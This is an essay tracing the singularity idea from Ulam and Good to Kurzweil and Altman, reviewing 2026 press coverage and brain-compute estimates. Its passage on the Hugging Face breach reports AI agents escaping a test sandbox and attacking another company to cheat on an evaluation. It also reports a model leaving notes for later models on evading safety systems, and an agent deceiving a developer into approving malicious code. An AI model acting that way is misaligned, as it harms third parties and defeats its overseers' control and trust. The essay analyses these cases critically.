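# The singularity and computer control of production: whether these ideas distort public debate about AI

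## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. A handful of mathematicians, writers and inventors developed the idea between the 1950s and 2005, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. In popular accounts, it is usually part of a longer story in which computers grow more powerful every year, become intelligent, become conscious, take over the economy and finally rule the people who built them.

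For decades, mainly futurists and novelists used the term "singularity". Now the heads of large artificial intelligence (AI) companies use it too. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). The word has had several meanings, and nobody can judge the remark without knowing which one Altman meant.

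### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

This use of the word "singularity" goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, by his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, so its behaviour nearby gives no value for it at that point. Ulam used the metaphor in one sentence, left it unclear which of the two men had chosen the word, and wrote nothing there about computers or intelligent machines.

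Von Neumann's published work from those years suggests the same. In *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann (1955) predicted a crisis because nuclear weapons, cheap energy and fast communications had outgrown the Earth. He argued that faster machinery had spread its effects over ever larger areas, and that the planet was running out of area. It had done little to shorten the time things take, he argued, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. The later idea of a singularity is different because it depends on machines that are no longer limited by human speed.

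The idea of such machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than people do. Its successors would design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but a runaway process also requires each gain in intelligence to make the next easy enough for the process to continue. On this point, Good wrote only that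 the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence before it. The same collection includes a remark at odds with the popular story. Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought that speed alone would not be enough and that an ultraintelligent machine would also need a vast number of parts working in parallel.

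Good thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also changed his mind about whether people should want it. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines as they took over. Good never called any of this a "singularity".

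Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of it in print, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* also treats that piece as the term's first appearance in its present sense. Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and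 a new reality rules".

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI as most people picture it. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also thought Good had stopped short of the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If the singularity failed to arrive, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would level off early in the twenty-first century, leaving very powerful computers that never "woke up".

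The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the book's first chapter, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, he defined the singularity as a coming period, rather than a point in time as Vinge had described it, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He based his argument on a trend of exponential and predictable improvement in information technology. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes him as saying that the twenty-first century will therefore bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress, rather than the hundred that people intuitively expect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported that he expected the singularity around 2045, a date he based partly on estimates of the brain's computing power.

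Kurzweil also placed the present near the "knee" of the curve, where it turns from mostly flat to mostly steep. An exponential curve has no such point, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. It also stays finite at every date, so the mathematical term "singularity" fits his thesis only loosely. In *Reinventing humanity*, a later restatement, he wrote that people will merge their brain power with computer power until no distinction remains between the biological and the mechanical. His prediction therefore doesn't include a separate race of machines that could rule people.

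### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, sorted these ideas into three schools in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, where he put Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves and that forecasters can date inventions, including AI, in advance. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play at Deep Blue's level. The third school, the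 intelligence explosion, is that of Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word, which Ulam had used in print in 1958, but his logical point is valuable. The core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any prediction about that period contradicts the strong horizon claim, and assuming that progress continues at its old pace once faster minds direct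 it contradicts the strong explosion claim.

Each of the three claims can hold without the other two, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory designs computer chips. In the first case, its engineers are all human, and they produce each generation a little sooner than the last, meeting every date on a plan they published decades before. Change is accelerating, but there is no horizon and no explosion. In the second case, chip design has stood still for thirty years when the laboratory happens upon a machine far more intelligent than its staff. The machine cannot design a better one, because the next step is too hard even for it, but nobody can foresee what it will propose on any subject. Only the horizon claim holds. In the third case, after the same thirty years without progress, the machine designs a better successor within a month, and that successor designs a better one within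 a week, until the machines reach the limits of physics. This is an explosion with no smooth curve leading up to it. If every machine also keeps to the single goal of faster chips, the staff can still use physics to predict roughly where the process will end, though they could not have designed any of the chips along the way.

How long an explosion would take is a separate question. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard one, which is over very quickly. *What are the differences between a singularity*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. The speed also depends on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes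 a loop in which AI improves its own software from loops that involve chip technology and chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays, because developers can train a new model sooner than anyone can build a factory.

These senses are easy to confuse. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That sounds more like Vinge, who listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs in his 2005 talk. Altman uses the word differently from both. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he described a gradual change in which each new capability becomes routine, people stay in control and daily life remains much the same. In that sense, his "in the singularity" means far less than most people would assume.

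### Programs, models and agents

In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early forerunner of the machines that Altman was talking about. It was an artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and evaluating it helped start Good thinking about ultraintelligence.

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that somebody wrote. A payroll program, for example, deducts tax because a programmer typed in the rule. A trained AI model acquires the rules that matter through training instead. Programmers set up a network of simple units, and each connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one affects the other. In the early scheme that Barrat describes, a connection gained weight when both its units were active at once. Modern training works mostly by correcting errors. The computer runs an example through the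 network, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

A training run repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the run's compute, which is much of what people mean when they say that AI depends on computing power. The weights normally don't change after the run ends. They are a file of numbers that determines how the model responds to any input, so copying the file copies the model.

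An AI agent is a model run by a program that gives it a task. The model produces a next step, such as a command or a web search, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. Such an agent can do a lot of damage without having a will of its own. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told him that the episode fell short of a singularity because the AI had set no goals of its own. It was pursuing a task that people had assigned, though by means nobody had anticipated, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

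### The popular chain

The popular story can now stand as five links, each supposed to follow from the one before:

1. Computing power keeps growing, without limit.
2. Enough computing power becomes intelligence, first at the human level and then far above it.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine becomes a mind with a will, which feels and has wants of its own.
4. Such minds come to control production: the factories, the farms, the power supply.
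5. Whoever controls production rules, and so the machines will rule.

Parts of the singularity claim are older than the word "singularity". In a 1951 lecture, quoted in a hostile essay on the subject in the magazine *Current Affairs*, Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and continued: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He moved directly from intelligence to control and did not mention factories there. The essay also describes the first steps of the argument as believers usually present them. They extrapolate from Moore's law and recent advances to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and then, through self-improvement, to superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all of it. *Current Affairs* calls this prospect "an immense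 logical jump".

Vinge is the only founding writer who comes close to all five links. He based his dates on the hardware trend, spoke of machines that are awake, expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and foresaw the end of the human era. But he did not think hardware was enough. He expected that writing the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His fear of the outcome also came directly from superhuman intelligence and had little to do with who runs the factories.

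A link in such a chain can fail because it is false, or because it is true but doesn't follow from the one before. For instance, computers already regulate much of the machinery in a chemical plant, and nobody had to build a mind with a will first. The links therefore need to be judged separately, since a person can accept the fourth in some form and reject the third, or take the fifth seriously for reasons unrelated to the first.

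The questions are which of the five links are misconceptions and whether they distort public debate about AI. These need separate answers, because a false belief may do little harm and a sound one may crowd out other issues. *Current Affairs* argues that superintelligence distorts debate by drawing attention away from surveillance, biased algorithms and the badly paid workers who label training data. Yudkowsky complained of distortion from the other side, writing that people read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, come away with none of the three theses, and conclude that the whole thing is "geek religion".

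## How the press presents the singularity

Most people who come across the idea of the singularity do so in a news story about something somebody said, roughly as Yudkowsky feared. Sam Altman's claim to be "in the singularity", made on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July 2026, is a good case to study because many outlets covered it at once. He added that he expected it to be "awesome for the world". Most of the journalists who reported the claim explained the word, usually in a single clause, but their explanations don't agree.

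### One remark, four definitions

Quiroz-Gutierrez covered Sam Altman's remark about the singularity for the business magazine *Fortune*, and Zahn (2026) covered it for the broadcaster ABC News in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. Tom's Hardware discussed it alongside OpenAI's computing bills in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*. Axios followed in August with a longer piece, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

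| Source | What the singularity is | Had it happened by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Machines begin accelerating their own evolution | Probably |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune* | AI surpasses humans | At some tasks, not at others |
| Zahn, ABC News | The technology can improve itself, and the progress that follows may be hard to control | Depends on whether people may take part |
| Tom's Hardware | A machine designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, until they outstrip human intelligence | No |

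Altman's claim, as Axios worded it, was probably right, because a process can begin while people still do most of the work. Hoque mentions one sign of this in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, which is compatible with the process having begun.

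*Fortune*'s definition doesn't specify whether AI must surpass people at one thing or at everything. Deep Blue surpassed them at chess in the 1990s, but no AI has surpassed them at everything. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus returns to a bet he made eighteen months earlier, which listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He counts no more than two that current systems can do. The count is his own, but even a much higher one would fall short of ten.

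In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the comparison between AI and human intelligence altogether. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails badly at others that any child can do, so they see no single scale on which to rank the two. In December, Brock (2026) similarly complained in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If they are right, "AI surpasses humans" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the task.

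Whether ABC's definition fits depends on whether "the technology" means a single model or the whole stock of AI tools together with the engineers who use them. Riemer and Peter point out that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so making a smarter one takes another training run, which people start, with data that people have curated. A single model therefore cannot improve itself. The tools and engineers together can, but in that sense computers have been improving themselves since engineers began using them to design chips.

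Altman was wrong by Good's definition, which Tom's Hardware uses. Scientific American clearly distinguishes the runaway systems that Good described, which don't exist yet, from computers that improve themselves in narrow domains, which do. Tom's Hardware also argues that capability per unit of compute should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion, whereas OpenAI's figures show the cost of capability rising. But the figures it gives don't measure that cost. OpenAI told investors that its spending on inference, the computing needed to run trained models, rose fourfold in 2025. That spending can rise because more people use the product, even if each answer gets cheaper. OpenAI's gross margin also fell from 40% to 33%, so its costs did grow faster than its revenue, but lower prices could have had the same effect.

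The reporters also attributed their definitions to Altman. Zahn writes in the first sentence that Altman claimed AI has reached a threshold at which it can improve itself, but quotes nothing from him about self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Altman announced the arrival of AI that surpasses humans. People who read only one of these stories would think Altman had made a definite claim, but which claim would depend on the story.

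None of the four stories in the table mentions that Altman hedged. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* reports him as saying that AI has been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, and that the present is one of those decisive periods when the curve can go one way or another.

Marcus blames the executives for not defining the term. As far as he knows, none of them has, and nobody except him has asked them to. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the reporters as much as to the executives. He then considers several meanings: growth beyond human control, a merger of people and AI through brain implants, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine that far surpasses any human. He finds that none of them fits. But his conclusion that "no matter how you slice it" the singularity has not arrived is too broad,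 because he never tests the weakest meaning, that AI has started to speed up AI research, for which Altman has the best case.

### What the executives said before and after

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 2025) is still the best guide to what Altman himself means by the singularity. It opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return. Yet the essay also describes the singularity as happening "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve".

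Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory. A remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, suggests a way to resolve the contradiction. Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet everything seems the same as before. A transition can therefore be both gentle and irreversible. But someone who notices nothing at the horizon is in no position to announce having crossed it, and the same applies to Altman.

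The essay comes closest to defining the singularity when it describes feedback loops. Scientists use AI to speed up AI research, the money AI earns pays for more infrastructure to run it, and robots may soon build other robots. Altman grants that scientists using AI tools is different from an AI updating its own code, and calls their work "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is close to Axios's definition and far from Good's, so Tom's Hardware is probably wrong to say that Altman was invoking Good's definition.

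Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, passed the "larval" caveat on to *Fortune*'s readers. He then offered the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that Altman "may indeed be right". This program repeatedly rewrote its own code and kept an archive of the versions that ran. Over 80 generations, its score on a test of coding ability rose from 20% to 50%. The program improved the code around its underlying language model, which the researchers did not retrain. The result shows that a program can improve its own code, but it has no bearing on whether we have passed a point of no return, which is what "event horizon" means.

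By 2026 the claim was common among people who run AI companies. Elon Musk made it in January, and on the 10th of that month the blog post *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) already listed him among those who had copied Altman's essay, though Marcus says Altman did the copying. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference by telling the audience that they were standing in "the foothills of the singularity". In July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. Axios quotes a version that adds a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, so this reason supports only the loosest reading of *Fortune*'s definition.

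Hassabis claimed less than Altman, since "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, and Marcus calls his phrase "safer". But Tom's Hardware observes that neither Hassabis nor Altman named a threshold for deciding whether the singularity has arrived. Without one, an executive can announce it in any year and nobody can show that the announcement is wrong.

Several people with expertise or a stake in the matter disagreed in public. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity and conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day at work, because it does not keep learning. *Sam Altman spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea AI”*, a summary of an Al Jazeera report on the Romanian site Playtech, cites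 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who takes "singularity" to mean AI that designs its own successors at a pace people can no longer control, and thinks the technology has not reached that level.

Axios gave more weight to what companies were doing. Hassabis was handing over day-to-day management of DeepMind to concentrate on AGI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company meant to automate machine learning research. Axios called these moves the clearest institutional evidence yet that AI's architects see something extraordinary approaching. They are good evidence of what these people believe, since people seldom leave such posts for an idea they think is empty, but the belief could still be wrong. Investors have often backed companies built on mistaken forecasts.

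Other journalists looked at the motives. Ars Technica, in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), had already described many of Altman's statements as "hustles" or "pitches", and reported that nearly 600,000 people had read the 2025 essay. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* mentions that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year. That motive is a good reason to ask Altman for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Anthropic, whose warnings he called "quite terrifying" without naming the company, is also a business with something to sell.

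In the autumn the news moved from promises to fears. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* says the coverage hardly examined where such claims came from. Its example is a *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called a risk of human extinction above 10% "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender, whom the magazine cites, objects that journalists treat industry insiders as experts whether they promise wonders or disasters, and put critics in a "sceptics box". She has a point about the interview, where an obvious question would have been how Hinton or anyone else arrived at 10%. But insiders also work with systems that outsiders have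 not seen, so a reporter who ignored them would lose the best-informed sources as well as the people promoting their products.

The vocabulary had also changed. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reported in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco or on technology blogs was about recursive self-improvement and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He had come to doubt that this was the right argument to have. "Recursive self-improvement" is at least a narrower term than "singularity", and it describes something people can look for.

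In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, Freddie deBoer replies to a writer who thought the singularity had already happened. He uses a different measure, changes in material life. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American infants died before their first birthday. By 1970 the figure was about 20, and it is now a little under 6, so most of the improvement came before the digital revolution. This is a fair test of Kurzweil's singularity, which was supposed to transform human life irreversibly, but not of Axios's, because machines could be speeding up their own development for years before affecting infant mortality.

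### Three readings of the Hugging Face breach

Much of the July coverage set Altman's remark beside the attack on Hugging Face, as if one might confirm the other. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models practise attacking software. It ran the models in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to have no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's account, summarised by Tom's Hardware, the models looked for a way out instead of solving the exercises. They found one through a flaw unknown to the software's makers, moved through OpenAI's research network and took the test solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

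Some early stories described a single agent. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn in Telling the Future, describes hundreds of agents coordinating the attack to get better test scores and says the incident reads like science fiction.

Readers could take the episode as an awakening, in which a machine acquired a will of its own. Few journalists said this explicitly, but several conveyed the idea by referring to films. Mint explained the singularity using *The Terminator*, in which an AI called Skynet becomes self-aware and decides that humanity is the greatest threat. SAYS, a Malaysian site, told readers that the *Terminator* films "are an example of the technological singularity". Playtech opened with *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence*.

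Almost nothing about what happened in July supports the story of an AI awakening. Riemer and Peter note that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. The surrounding program, not the model, stored the goal and fed it back in at every step, and nothing would have happened without that program and its prompt. They blame the story on "anthropomorphic seduction", the illusion that a system that talks like a person must have a mind.

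The press most often presented the breach as the work of an agent gone rogue. The Week used almost those words, and Zahn wrote of a "self-directed hack", following OpenAI's own description of an autonomous attack. Riemer and Peter object that this blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering. They call the breach a "gross failure of security governance". The models were carrying out a test that people had set, using loopholes those people had left open.

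There is good support for this last reading. Marcus points out that a human at OpenAI launched the test, that a physical firewall would have stopped it and that OpenAI's ordinary guardrails were not in place. He calls it a drill. A company can correct everything on his list, and responsibility stays with people who can answer for it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an older warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that fits this case well: debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people whose decisions lead to the harm.

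One objection is that weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. If the payroll program from the earlier example ran in the same insecure sandbox, it would keep deducting tax and never try to leave. OpenAI's agents searched for a vulnerability, found one that the software's makers had missed, and went on to another company's servers, though no one had told them to do any of this. People set the overall goal, as Riemer and Peter insist, but the models worked out the intermediate goals themselves.

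The argument from fixed weights is also weaker than it looks. The News International reports that the model left notes telling future models how to escape safety systems. If so, a later model might have learned from those notes, even though this one learned nothing. The problem was also not limited to OpenAI. Axios describes an Anthropic agent that, in an unusually permissive test, invented identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. Britain's AI Security Institute made the episode public. A badly built sandbox would explain one breach, but similar conduct in another company's models suggests that the models are part of the cause.

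Riemer and Peter partly concede this when they write that such systems "sometimes run in directions we forgot to fence off". Their reading is the best guide to who was responsible and what OpenAI should have fixed first, but it explains the agents' behaviour less well. "Gone rogue" is an adequate description of that behaviour if it means only that the agents pursued an assigned task by means nobody had authorised. However, many readers will take the phrase to mean more, particularly when the next paragraph mentions Skynet.

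### Older coverage and the studies of it

Earlier journalists covering the singularity had less to check. Markoff (2016), in *The New York Times*, wrote that the idea rested on Moore's law and that Moore's law seemed about to stall. This counts against Kurzweil's version but hardly affects Good's, which depends on better design. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and emphasised that Vinge wrote novels. Dvorsky and Naam replied with *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, in which they debated whether the sceptics were right. Their debate was about a prophecy, whereas by 2026 the people making the claim were running laboratories and reporters could ask them for measurements. Naam also had something more definite to dispute by then. Smith mentions a guest post from September in which Naam argued that an intelligence explosion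 is not imminent.

Researchers analyse large collections of text to study press coverage in general, since a handful of articles cannot represent it. Fast and Horvitz, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, studied thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* by tracking keywords and measuring how positive or negative the articles were. They found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits in fields such as healthcare. A single score for a newspaper's tone would not show that fear and hope can both increase in its coverage.

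Anthis and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They collected 530,445 English-language newspaper articles published from January 2018 to June 2024, in papers including *The Times*, *China Daily* and *The Times of India*, and kept 371,312 after removing short and badly scanned ones. They added about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. A computer model then placed words used in similar ways near each other in a space of many dimensions and identified clusters of neighbouring words as topics. The researchers read the texts most typical of these topics and discussed the topics in interviews with 44 AI professionals. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part in both rounds.

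The resulting map covers three debates about AI. The first is over whether engineers design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second is over where an AI system falls between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind". The third is over how people should use AI, and above all whether to speed up or slow down its development. The professionals also found it hard to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and used frames, which are ready-made ways of presenting an issue, to help them decide. The quarrel over Hugging Face fits this pattern. "Awakening" and "security failure" lie towards opposite ends of the second debate, and anyone who chooses one of these terms has largely decided whom to blame.

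Neither study was designed to measure whether the coverage was accurate. Counting how often "singularity" appears near "control" can miss differences in what two newspapers mean by "singularity". Anthis and colleagues also used very broad search terms, including "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle", so the singularity can only be a small part of what they collected. Their main analysis used only the text within two sentences of a search term, about 84 words per article, though models built on whole articles gave similar results.

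Counting words in newspapers cannot show what readers believed afterwards. The interviews record beliefs, but only those of managers, data scientists and researchers whom the team found through online AI events. The occupations listed include no journalists or editors, so the study cannot explain why reporters chose their definitions. The newspaper articles end in June 2024, a year before Altman wrote that the takeoff had started.

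## From computing power to intelligence

People often treat the second step in the popular argument, that enough computing power becomes intelligence, as the whole idea of the singularity. The futurist Leonhard, in *Preparing for the Singularity*, takes the singularity from Kurzweil and describes it as the moment when computers "finally trump and then surpass human brains in computing power". He adds that machines may then go beyond their original programming, but doesn't explain why more computing power would lead to this.

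Kurzweil himself made separate forecasts for hardware and software. In 2005 he expected that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by around 2020, and that the software would take about a decade longer. His hardware forecast required an estimate of the brain's capacity, and so does checking whether computers have passed it.

### How many operations a second is a brain?

Because neurons don't carry out arithmetic instructions that could be counted, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from a part whose job computers could already do. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output fibres signal about a million edges and movements, ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect each one. Multiplying the three numbers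 gives a billion instructions per second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain.

Kurzweil used a version of this estimate and added two similar ones. One started from software that locates sounds as well as people do, and again came to about 10^14. The other started from a simulation of a small piece of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and came to 10^15. He then chose 10^16 to be on the safe side. He took the agreement between the methods as a sign that they were right, but all three scale up from a small, specialised part and assume that the rest of the brain works in much the same way, so they are all wrong if that assumption is wrong.

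He also argued that precision hardly matters, because hardware improves so fast that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the singularity by only about eight years. This is a fair point about when the hardware will arrive, but it doesn't apply to the software.

The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any intellectual task a brain can, given the right software. Floating point operations are additions, multiplications and similar calculations on numbers in a form like scientific notation.

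Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that pass between neurons. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That means 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

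People dispute almost every number in this calculation. Some experts think a neuron does far more than a simple model can capture, and one detailed model implies a total of about 10^21. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, since it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected is missing. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his figures "lightly" and concedes that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

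The figures also show less than most people suppose. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count gives a number that is enough for a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer, and the count doesn't help with the design.

### Dividing a supercomputer by a brain

The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, China. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), it performs 2,198.40 petaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November. Dividing its speed by each estimate of the brain's speed gives its size in "brains".

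| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | "Brains" in LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | about 22,000 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10^15 | about 2,200 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | about 220 |
| Carlsmith, level he thinks probably more than enough | 10^21 | about 0.002 |

Kurzweil correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K Computer did so in 2011, and TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) lists it at 10.51 petaflop/s. Nobody reported that it had become intelligent. LineShine is about 200 times faster and earned its rank by solving a very large set of linear equations. The payroll program from the first section would run faster on LineShine, but it would still do the same task.

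A computer a thousand times faster than LineShine would still do only what its program makes it do, so the payroll example holds whichever estimate of the brain's speed is right. That includes the estimate in the last row, 10^21 operations per second, which a defender of the popular claim could cite to argue that no listed machine is fast enough and the experiment hasn't yet taken place.

One could also object that LineShine is the wrong machine to test. The TOP500 ranking uses very precise arithmetic, while AI work mostly needs less precision. Experts told Reuters that the result did not make LineShine the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). TOP500 ranks it fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work, at 7.92 × 10^18 operations per second.

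Most new hardware now goes to AI data centres that do not appear on the list. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. At low precision, one H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, but without software the chip has no intelligence and cannot even play chess.

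These comparisons show that speed is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Dettmers (2015), a critic of Kurzweil's forecast, notes that researchers already had solid ideas for neural networks in the 1990s but could not use them because computers were too slow. Progress came quickly once they began running the networks on graphics chips.

### The complexity brake

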